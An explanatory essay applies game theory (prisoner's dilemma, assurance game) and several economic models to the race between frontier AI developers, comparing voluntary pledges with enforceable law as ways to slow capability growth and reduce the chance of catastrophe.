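# Voluntary Restraint and Binding Law as Different Games for AI Developers

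## The game between AI developers: players, choices and payoffs

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies compete, yet several of their leaders have said that the whole industry should move more slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount these events in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which presents a mathematical model of two competing firms. One obstacle they name is the worry at each firm that its competitors would carry on at full speed while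 it held back.

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It describes the developers' problem mainly as a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In either game, a developer might hold back voluntarily or because a law requires it. Voluntary restraint is restraint that no court or regulator can enforce, such as a pledge, a company policy or an accord without legal force. Binding law is a rule that public authorities can enforce through fines, court orders or the loss of permission to operate. The failure of a pledge does not by itself show that a law would fail, even if the pressure to race is the same, because a law with penalties changes what a developer gets from racing and a pledge often does not.

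### What racing and restraint mean in practice

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, describe a careful developer as one that tests a system's safety and security during development and studies its likely social effects before release. The developer is also willing to delay a release until it has established that the system poses no risk to the public, and to abandon a project that falls short of a high standard of safety.

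In the simple game, a developer can restrain, which means accepting the delay and cost of such precautions, or race, which means working at full speed with fewer of them. Suppose a company has finished training a model, and proper tests for dangerous capabilities would take another six weeks. Restraint means running the tests and holding the model back if the results are bad. Racing means releasing it on schedule, after whatever testing fits into the time left.

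Precautions cost money, but the time they take may matter more. The first company to offer a new kind of system can win customers who then find it expensive to switch, and it can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its competitors do. Askell and colleagues are cautious about this point because latecomers can use the leader's research and know more about the market when they enter it. Some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Both games assume that speed is worth something, since developers would otherwise have little reason to cut safety work.

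Under restraint, developers all keep up an acceptable level of safety work but can still compete in research and development.

Real choices also come in degrees. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm picks a speed between zero ("pausing") and one ("racing") and can change it at any moment. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness and rises at a constant rate. A game with only two choices omits this detail, but it keeps the conflict between what is best for one developer and what is best for both, and a reader can check every outcome by hand.

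### The four payoffs

In this game, two developers in the same position, A and B, each choose whether to race or restrain without knowing what the other will do. Each assigns a number, its payoff, to each of the four possible outcomes. The payoff covers everything the developer cares about, including revenue, market position and the chance of a disaster. That chance belongs in both payoffs because one company's recklessness can ruin the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits for good, even if only one of them had passed the safety threshold. Askell and colleagues believe that developers care about more than profit, but often treat them as pure profit-seekers to study a kind of worst case.

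The usual letters for the four payoffs, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), are these:

- R, the "reward", is what each developer gets if both restrain.
- P, the "punishment", is what each gets if both race.
- T, the "temptation", is what a developer gets by racing while the other restrains.
- S, the "sucker" payoff, is what a developer gets by restraining while the other races.

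The "punishment" payoff, P, is the poor result that two developers bring on each other when both race. It has nothing to do with fines or courts.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and four of them match the payoffs above. Cooperation is more likely when companies gain a lot from mutual restraint (a high R), lose a lot from mutual racing (a low P), gain little by exploiting a rival's restraint (a low T), and lose little when a rival exploits theirs (an S that is not too low). The fifth is trust, which is a belief about what the other company will do, not a payoff. In a single round of play, trust matters only in the assurance game.

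### A prisoner's dilemma: T = 8

Let R = 6, P = 3, S = 0 and T = 8. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both restrain, each gets 6. They lose some time, but neither falls behind and their systems are safer. If A races while B restrains, A gets 8 because it reaches the market first and takes customers that B would have had. B gets 0 because its precautions slowed it down, it fell behind, and it still faces the risk that A created. If B races while A restrains, B gets 8 and A gets 0 for the same reasons. If both race, each gets 3 because neither gains a lead and both face the extra risk.

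A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. If B restrains, A gets 6 by restraining and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 3 by racing. Racing is A's best response in both cases, which makes it A's dominant choice. B has the same payoffs, so racing is dominant for B too. Both therefore race and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both restrained.

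A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Mutual racing is an equilibrium because a developer that switched to restraint by itself would see its payoff drop from 3 to 0. Mutual restraint is not, because either developer could raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by racing. The two outcomes in which only one developer races are not equilibria either, because the restrained developer could raise its payoff from 0 to 3 by racing too.

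Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S give a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment with such payoffs at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, but their sizes matter in determining whether a penalty outweighs the gain from racing.

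### An assurance game: T = 5

The payoff from racing against a restrainer might be 5 instead of 8, for example because the risk of a disaster cancels much of the lead's value, or because customers distrust a system whose developer skipped tests.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Mutual restraint still gives each developer 6, and mutual racing still gives each 3. If only one developer races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The lone racer still gets more than its rival, but less than the 6 it would have got by restraining.

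That is enough to change the best responses. If B restrains, A gets 6 by restraining and 5 by racing, so A should restrain. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 3 by racing, so A should race. Neither developer has a dominant choice any more, and each does best by matching the other. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both prefer mutual restraint, but if they are already racing, neither wants to stop alone and fall from 3 to 0.

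This game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, but either can leave the other and hunt a hare alone. In general, R must be higher than both T and P, and both of those must be higher than S.

If A has no idea what B will choose, it can treat B's two choices as equally likely. Restraint then brings A an average of 3 (half of 6 plus half of 0), and racing brings an average of 4 (half of 5 plus half of 3). The choice with the higher average is called risk-dominant, and here that is racing. In an assurance game, racing is risk-dominant whenever T + P is greater than R + S, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains; here the sums are 8 and 6. So two developers who would both be content to restrain may still race because each is unsure what the other will do.

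### Which table fits AI developers

Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of scenarios built on classic games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which deals with rival states, not companies, attributes to Katzke and Futerman, and to Young, the view that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. They argue that a race makes great-power conflict and loss of control so much more likely that mutual restraint is the only sound course for a rational state.

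Both descriptions can hold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and a slower, safer pace can each be an equilibrium, and at high risk only the slower pace is. The game developers face therefore depends partly on how dangerous their systems are to the developers themselves.

The developers' payoffs may also differ. Suppose that A's temptation is 8 and B's is 5. A will race whatever B does. B would prefer to restrain if A did, but it knows A will race, so it races too and gets 3 instead of 0. Both developers therefore end up racing even if racing is the dominant choice for only one of them, provided that the other knows this.

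There are also more than two frontier developers. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) extended the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players. He assumed that all players have the same dominant choice and that each is better off the more of the others give it up. He then asked how many players must hold back for those who do so to be better off than if nobody had. Sometimes all of them must. In other cases a smaller group gains from its own restraint, although the players who stay out gain even more. AI developers in such a group could therefore benefit from restraint even if a rival refused to join.

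### Hockey helmets, promises and laws

Schelling opened the same paper with ice hockey. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick, *Newsweek* asked in 1969 why players would not wear helmets voluntarily. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted that going without was foolish but said he did it because the others did. If the league forced the players to wear helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind."

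Schelling never says which game the hockey players are in, and their reasons fit two different games. A player who thinks a helmet slows him down would gain an edge by leaving it off even if everyone else wore one, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who only fears standing out would gladly wear one once the others did, as in the assurance game. Some retellings, including a column in the Taipei Times (2005), add that players favour a helmet rule in secret ballots, but the 1973 paper reports no such vote.

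Another player, Don Awrey, saw Green's injury and promised to start wearing a helmet, whatever anybody said. Schelling remarks drily that viewers of a Boston television channel knew Awrey did not wear one.

Awrey's promise did not change his payoffs, so he had the same reasons to play bareheaded as before. A developer that pledges to finish its tests is in the same position when the release date arrives. If the other developer restrains itself, the first table still gives 8 for racing and 6 for keeping the pledge. A promise changes those payoffs only if breaking it brings some loss, for instance because staff resign or customers leave, and it then restrains the developer about as much as that loss does. In an assurance game, a promise can also help by changing what the other developer expects.

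A law that penalizes racing reduces a developer's payoff from racing by the size of the sanction. Schelling noticed that a compulsory rule can also change payoffs by changing how a choice looks to others. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but a baseball player doesn't look timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a developer that voluntarily delays a release may look slow to its investors, but might not if the law required the same delay of everyone.

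Schelling divided problems of this kind by what it takes to solve them. In some, a good outcome holds by itself once everyone expects it, so talking may be enough. Others, including the prisoner's dilemma, need coercion, an enforceable contract or some other way of tying the players' choices together. Passing a statute does not guarantee that kind of enforcement, because the penalty may be smaller than the gain from racing, or the regulator may never learn of the violation. The remaining question is which rules, penalties and enforcers would make racing the worse choice for a frontier developer.

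## Why voluntary restraint fails when racing always pays

The payoffs of 8, 6, 3 and 0 that made racing the dominant choice were only illustrative. Several researchers have built models that derive the payoffs from more basic quantities, such as the time a developer saves by skipping precautions, the chance of a disaster and the value of winning. They can use these models to work out when racing is a developer's best choice whatever its rival does, and how little a developer achieves by holding back alone.

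### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016, presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

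A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for "enmity", and when e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams have the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but this hurts the team only if it would have won anyway (probability 1/n). Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the expected loss, at s = µ/(en). If that formula gives 1 or more, they keep complete safety.

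For example, when µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. Each of the five then has an 8 percent chance of building a successful AI, compared with 20 percent if all had stayed completely safe. Yet a team that returned to complete safety alone would cut its chance to about 3 percent. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, so its safety level is less likely to matter, while a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

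Information about capabilities can also raise the risk. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the team just behind the leader can overtake it by setting its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap in capability, and at e = 1 it loses nothing by trying. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to the size of the gap. A leader with a narrow advantage of 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

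The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A larger field can be safer, however, if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. The teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to check whether a rival is keeping its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep adjusting their speed, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

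### Speed against the chance of disaster

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race as a fixed number of development steps, W. A developer that shows restraint pays for safety precautions and completes one step per round, while a developer that races skips them and completes s steps per round, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a prize, B, and developers who finish together share it. With probability p, racing ends in a setback or disaster that wipes out everything the racer earned.

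Developers also earn a small amount in each round. If the prize is large and close, these earnings hardly matter, and the four payoffs become simple. Han and colleagues compare average earnings per round, so finishing sooner counts in a developer's favour. In units of B/W, the prize spread over W rounds, the payoffs are:

- R = 1/2, because two restrained developers finish together and split the prize.
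- S = 0, because a restrained developer loses to a racer.
- T = (1 − p)s, because a lone racer takes the whole prize s times as fast, unless disaster strikes.
- P = (1 − p)s/2, because two racers finish equally fast and split the prize.

Both developers do better under mutual restraint than under mutual racing when R > P, which requires (1 − p)s < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/s.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers, who tend to imitate whoever earns more, to find out which choice they would settle on. The risk-dominant choice usually spreads. Restraint is risk-dominant when R + S > T + P, which here means 1/2 > (3/2)(1 − p)s, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/(3s).

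If p lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), both developers would be better off with mutual restraint, but racing spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. If racing makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the zone runs from 1 − 1/1.5, about 33 percent, to 1 − 1/4.5, about 78 percent. They call the range below it the innovation zone, where racing spreads and leaves both developers better off. They call the range above it the compliance zone, where restraint spreads and leaves both better off.

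| Chance of disaster, p (s = 1.5) | R | S | T | P | Better for both | Choice that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Racing | Racing |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Restraint | Racing |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | Restraint | Racing |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.075 | Restraint | Restraint |

The dilemma zone contains two different games. At a 50 percent chance of disaster, T (the payoff from racing while the rival restrains) is greater than R (the payoff when both restrain), so racing is the dominant choice and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 percent, T is less than R, so a developer would restrain if it were sure its rival would too. The game changes at p = 1 − 1/(2s), or about 67 percent when s = 1.5. A promise that both developers believed could therefore be enough to secure restraint when the chance of disaster is between 67 and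 78 percent, but not when it is between 33 and 67 percent.

Han and colleagues warn that regulation in the innovation zone could reduce welfare, by which they mean the developers' average payoff, excluding harm to anyone else. At s = 1.5, a race with a 30 percent chance of disaster falls in the innovation zone because the extra speed makes up for the developers' own expected losses. If the public's losses counted too, mutual restraint would become the better outcome at a lower chance of disaster.

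In one variant of the model, a disaster hurts restrained rivals as well as the racer. This does not move the boundaries for a close prize, since a restrained developer that has already lost the prize has little left to lose. Adding competitors has a much larger effect. With five teams, the dilemma zone at s = 1.5 runs from 33 to 94 percent, because one racer is enough to beat everyone who restrains.

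All of these developers compete on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places them in networks where a few have many competitors and most have only a few. Unsafe racing is much less common there, and the paper suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected firms. It is doubtful how far this applies to frontier developers, since there are so few of them and they mostly compete directly with one another.

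### Why copying a rival's last move doesn't help

In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can restrain in the first round and then copy the other player's last move. With the payoffs 8, 6, 3 and 0, a constant racer who meets such a copier gets 8 once and 3 in every later round, or 35 over ten rounds. Two copiers each get 6 every round, or 60. The threat of retaliation makes restraint worthwhile even though no court enforces it.

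Han and colleagues included this strategy in their race and found that it did not help when the prize was close. At s = 1.5, a racer completes one and a half steps in the first round while the copier completes one. The copier then starts racing too, but it is half a step behind a rival that moves just as fast, so it never catches up and the racer takes the whole prize. Retaliation takes away only some of the racer's small earnings from each round. The threshold for restraint to spread therefore stays at 1 − 1/(3s), the same as if the restrained developer never retaliated.

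Copying works better when the prize is far away. In races of a million rounds, regular earnings matter more than the prize, and so does losing them when a rival retaliates. If unsafe work is unlikely to be found out, copiers in these long races can hold their own against racers at lower levels of risk than developers who always restrain themselves can.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the prisoner's dilemma account of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people). It disputes that racing is the dominant choice, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If a developer's own choice decides what its rival does, the developer should compare 6 for mutual restraint with 3 for mutual racing, not 8 for racing alone with 6, and restraint is the better choice. But this requires the rival to respond early enough to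 take away the gain from racing. In the short race of Han and colleagues, the rival's response comes after one round, which is already too late.

Their result depends on the harsh rule that a developer half a step behind gets nothing. In a real market, the second company to release a product may still do well.

### What a month of delay costs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a milder rule, under which a lead improves a developer's chances without deciding the outcome. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose how much of their computing power to use to make their models more capable. Each also uses 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe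 at any lab destroys the value of all three.

Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before the models become more capable, but the labs also spend more months running dangerous models. In Gan's baseline, the extra learning matters more. If safety researchers learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and neither competing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

A common rule is a limit that applies to every competing developer at once. Gan defines the hurdle as the amount of danger that one more month of delay must remove to be worth accepting. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the risk added up over time. A cumulative hazard of 0.01 is about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If the hurdle is 1 percent a month, a month's delay must lower cumulative hazard by at least 0.01.

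Under a common rule, the hurdle is r, the monthly discount rate. All the labs slow down together, so none loses its place and the only cost is that their profits arrive a month later. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year.

For a lab that competes with others, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, here three. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start matters. Gan sets it at 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, and Gan sets it at one half.

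The formula follows from comparing what a lab gains and loses if it alone delays by a month:

1. The danger from its own models falls, but the danger from its rivals' models does not. Since each lab causes 1/N of the total, the lab gets only a third of the benefit that a delay by all three would bring.
2. Its profits arrive a month later, which costs it r, or 0.25 percent of its expected value.
3. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3 percent to about 31.7 percent. Given the size of the prize, this costs it another 2.5 percent of its expected value, which is κ(N − 1)π/N.

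The lab therefore loses 2.75 percent. Because it gets only a third of the benefit, it will accept a month of delay only if the total benefit is at least three times its loss, or about 8.3 percent. That is 33 times the 0.25 percent required under a common rule. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3 percent.

The difference in hurdles leads to very different speeds:

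| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69-month takeoff is an extreme benchmark, since spending only 0.06 percent of computing power on capability research nearly stops that research. A rule that applied to all developers and delayed the end of takeoff by only a year would still lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

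Competition for the prize explains most, but not all, of the speed in this table. If the labs still competed for the prize but each took full account of the danger from its own models, they would spend 3.1 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent. Racing at 50 percent requires both competition for the prize and labs that disregard most of the harm they might do to each other.

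Stricter safety requirements would help less than one might expect, because labs would respond to the lower danger by racing faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 percent. With a common rule on speed as well, the chance would be about 4 percent.

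Gan finds one way to slow the race without limiting speed directly. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each lab's research would make everyone's models more dangerous, including its own. The labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. But real labs publish late and keep some work private, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

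### When only one lab restrains

Suppose that one of Gan's three labs slows down to the pace of the common rule, and the other two are free to respond. They cut their own capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint gives similar proportions:

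| Restrained lab's spending on capability research | Rivals' spending | Chance of catastrophe, one lab restrains | Chance of catastrophe, all restrain | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals had not slowed down at all, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61 percent. Each lab causes a third of the danger, so one lab's restraint cannot remove much more than a third unless the others restrain themselves too.

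In Gan's model, rivals slow down after a small act of restraint only if the prize is large compared with the value that a lab keeps even when it loses. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize three times that value, which is also Gan's baseline.

If all three labs pledged to slow to the pace of the common rule, each would do better by speeding up again while the others kept the pledge. At that pace, another month of delay removes a cumulative hazard of only 0.25 percent, but a competing lab requires 8.3 percent to justify the wait. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary and does not mention speed, to leave the race as fast as it was.

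### How far Gan's numbers can be trusted

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe are judgments, not measurements, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, and sets κ so that this is their best choice. The hurdle of 8.3 percent is therefore how much a month would have to be worth for labs facing such a danger to race that fast, not an observation of how much any company values a month.

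When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle for a competing lab drops to 1.7 percent a month. That is still 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule, but the rule now lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Removing competition for the prize also closes less of the gap between racing and a common rule, 69 percent compared with 91 percent in the baseline. If the labs first take full account of their own danger, removing competition closes only 20 percent of the gap, down from 39.

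If the danger is below about 12 percent, the labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize, because they want their profits sooner and bear only part of the danger. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have produced median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

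The model leaves out the money that labs earn from customers along the way. It also has each lab choose one level of research and keep to it, so a lab cannot respond to what a rival does. Both simplifications could change the speeds, but they matter less for the basic comparison, since a lab that slows down alone still removes only its own part of the danger and loses ground to its rivals.

### Dividing the industry among more firms

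In Gan's baseline, the race speeds up as more labs compete. Two labs would devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four labs would devote 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent chance. Each new lab in this comparison brings its own computing power, but Gan assumes that the total danger at any given pace stays the same.

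*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety. According to the abstract of Dziuda's seminar *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (2026), finishing times are partly random, and the chance of catastrophe depends on how much the first firm to finish put into speed compared with safety. A catastrophe causes every firm a large loss.

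As the number of firms grows, each devotes more of its resources to speed and less to safety. The industry moves faster and becomes more dangerous, even though its total spending does not rise. Past a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model, finds a similar range of conditions, and calls it the "suicide region".

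One of the three economists had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), the danger depends only on the least careful player, and two competitors can be the worst case. Adding more makes each of them more careful, because a small cut in safety is then less likely to change who wins, while the loss from a catastrophe remains almost as large. This result holds when the prize is small compared with that loss. Polborn's players also have no fixed pool of resources to divide between speed and safety. Whether more firms mean more danger therefore depends on how the firms' resources and risks combine, so a regulator could not safely rely on mergers alone.

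Polborn's model leaves less room for restraint itself. The player who values winning most determines how much caution everyone can sustain, because being more careful than a rival lowers a player's chance of winning without making the world safer. If a small technical advantage is likely to decide the contest, all players abandon caution completely, even if they fear catastrophe far more than they value winning.

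Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow that a single firm can make a difference if it convincingly commits to a slower, safer course. Its competitors should then slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. But a promise is not convincing if the firm would profit from breaking it. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in going faster, since a rule that also binds their rivals would let them spend more on safety without falling behind.

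## When each developer would hold back if the others did

A promise to slow down is convincing when the developer making it would lose by breaking it. In an assurance game, every developer is in that position as long as the others keep their promises, so no court has to enforce the promises. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished this game from the prisoner's dilemma in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper on how much a society should save and invest.

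### Isolation and assurance

Sen's "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. An agreement to cooperate needs enforcement because each player would gain by breaking it, even if they were certain everyone else would keep it. His "assurance problem" is an assurance game in which cooperating is a player's best choice only if all the others cooperate. Players in this game don't need enforcement if they have enough confidence in one another, though a law could help give them that confidence.

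Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, points out that it is hard to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game when there are many players. One person in a large population barely affects the total amount of cooperation, so defecting usually stays the better choice unless the value of cooperating jumps when the last holdout joins. Frontier developers are few, and each is large enough to change the danger that all of them face, so an assurance game is easier to imagine among them than in a large population.

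Hammond also considers players who act as if their choice influenced everyone else's, although they know it doesn't. Such players can sustain cooperation even in the isolation paradox, but only if enough of the population thinks this way.

### How sure a developer has to be

Askell and colleagues give a condition for when cooperation is rational. Let p be the probability, in one developer's judgment, that the other will restrain. In the notation of the four payoffs, the developer should restrain if

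pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

With the payoffs 6, 5, 3 and 0, a developer that restrains gains 1 if the other developer also restrains and loses 3 if the other races. It should therefore restrain only if it is more than 75 percent sure that the other will. If T, the payoff for racing while the other restrains, is 8 instead of 5, a developer does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will restrain.

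More rivals make the condition harder to meet. If one racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone else, a developer with four rivals needs to be 75 percent sure that all four will hold back. If it treats their choices as independent, it has to be about 93 percent sure of each.

The factors that favour cooperation work partly by lowering how confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back. If T falls from 5 to 4, for instance because customers avoid a developer that skipped tests, 60 percent confidence is enough. The rival can work this out too, so it has more reason to expect restraint. Askell and colleagues observe that trust and incentives reinforce each other in this way, and that the process also runs in reverse. One apparent betrayal can lower trust on both sides, even if it was a mistake or a misreading, so some forgiveness is useful.

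A close race makes cooperation harder because a small burst of speed is more likely to change who leads. Askell and colleagues mention a promise that OpenAI made in 2018 with this problem in mind. OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first.

Repeated dealings can also make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game, if progress is slow enough for retaliation to matter. Askell and colleagues add that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but the reverse isn't always true. A regulator that doesn't know which game it faces can therefore prepare for the prisoner's dilemma.

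### When a disaster outweighs the prize

The case against calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma depends on the size of the possible disaster. Suppose two developers each value winning at 10, losing at −10 and a disaster at −90, compared with 0 if both hold back. If either races, the winner's system causes a disaster with probability q. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

A developer that races alone has an expected payoff of 10(1 − q) − 90q, where q is the probability of disaster. This is below 0, the payoff from mutual restraint, when q exceeds 10 percent. In general, if winning is worth W and a disaster means a loss of D, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when q exceeds W/(W + D).

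| Chance of disaster, q | T | R | P | S | Confidence needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | No confidence is enough |
| 15% | −5 | 0 | −13.5 | −22 | 63% |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | 44% |
| 30% | −20 | 0 | −27 | −34 | 26% |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the others are assurance games. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the game would change from the first kind to the second at a 1 percent chance of disaster. On this view, an agreement can hold without enforcement even if developers think disaster is unlikely, as long as they think it would be much worse than winning is good and believe the others will keep to the agreement.

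Fear of a rival's victory makes a developer need more confidence that the rival will hold back, but it cannot turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the value of losing does not appear in the threshold. If losing is worth −50 instead of −10, a developer that puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent has to be 71 percent sure that its rival will hold back, up from 44 percent. Two developers who fear each other's victory may therefore race even though each would prefer to hold back if the other did.

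The figure of −90 is a more serious difficulty. It may suit a chief executive who cares about humanity's survival, but a company that cares only about profit cannot lose more than everything it has. Askell and colleagues note that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes whose cost exceeds what they could pay. If a disaster is no worse for a company than losing the race, both are worth −10 and the threshold rises from 10 to 50 percent. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, the race is then a prisoner's dilemma only if companies ignore losses beyond their own.

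Mutual restraint may be worth less than 0. A company might run short of money during a long pause, and some of its leaders might hope that advanced AI will extend their own lives. If mutual restraint is worth −5, racing remains tempting until the chance of disaster reaches 15 percent.

The model also assumes that the chance of disaster is the same whether one developer races or two, so a developer that joins a race adds no danger. This may make the game look worse than it is. If each racer's system brought its own separate chance of disaster, joining would add to the danger. With the original values, once that chance was above about 11 percent, restraint would be better even against a racer, so developers would not need assurance that others would hold back.

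### Two firms at the edge of safety

In the simple model, each developer chooses once between racing and holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep changing their speed, so the question is when a slower pace can last. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that slower development would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the losses of others.

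A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. If both firms advance together, each still gains at rate α − β. The safety threshold rises at speed g, which is less than the firms' full speed of 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike even during a pause, at a rate called the hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and a leader that is not too far above the threshold eventually waits for its rival and for safety to catch up. When the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold, they advance at g, the speed at which safety advances, with no risk of disaster.

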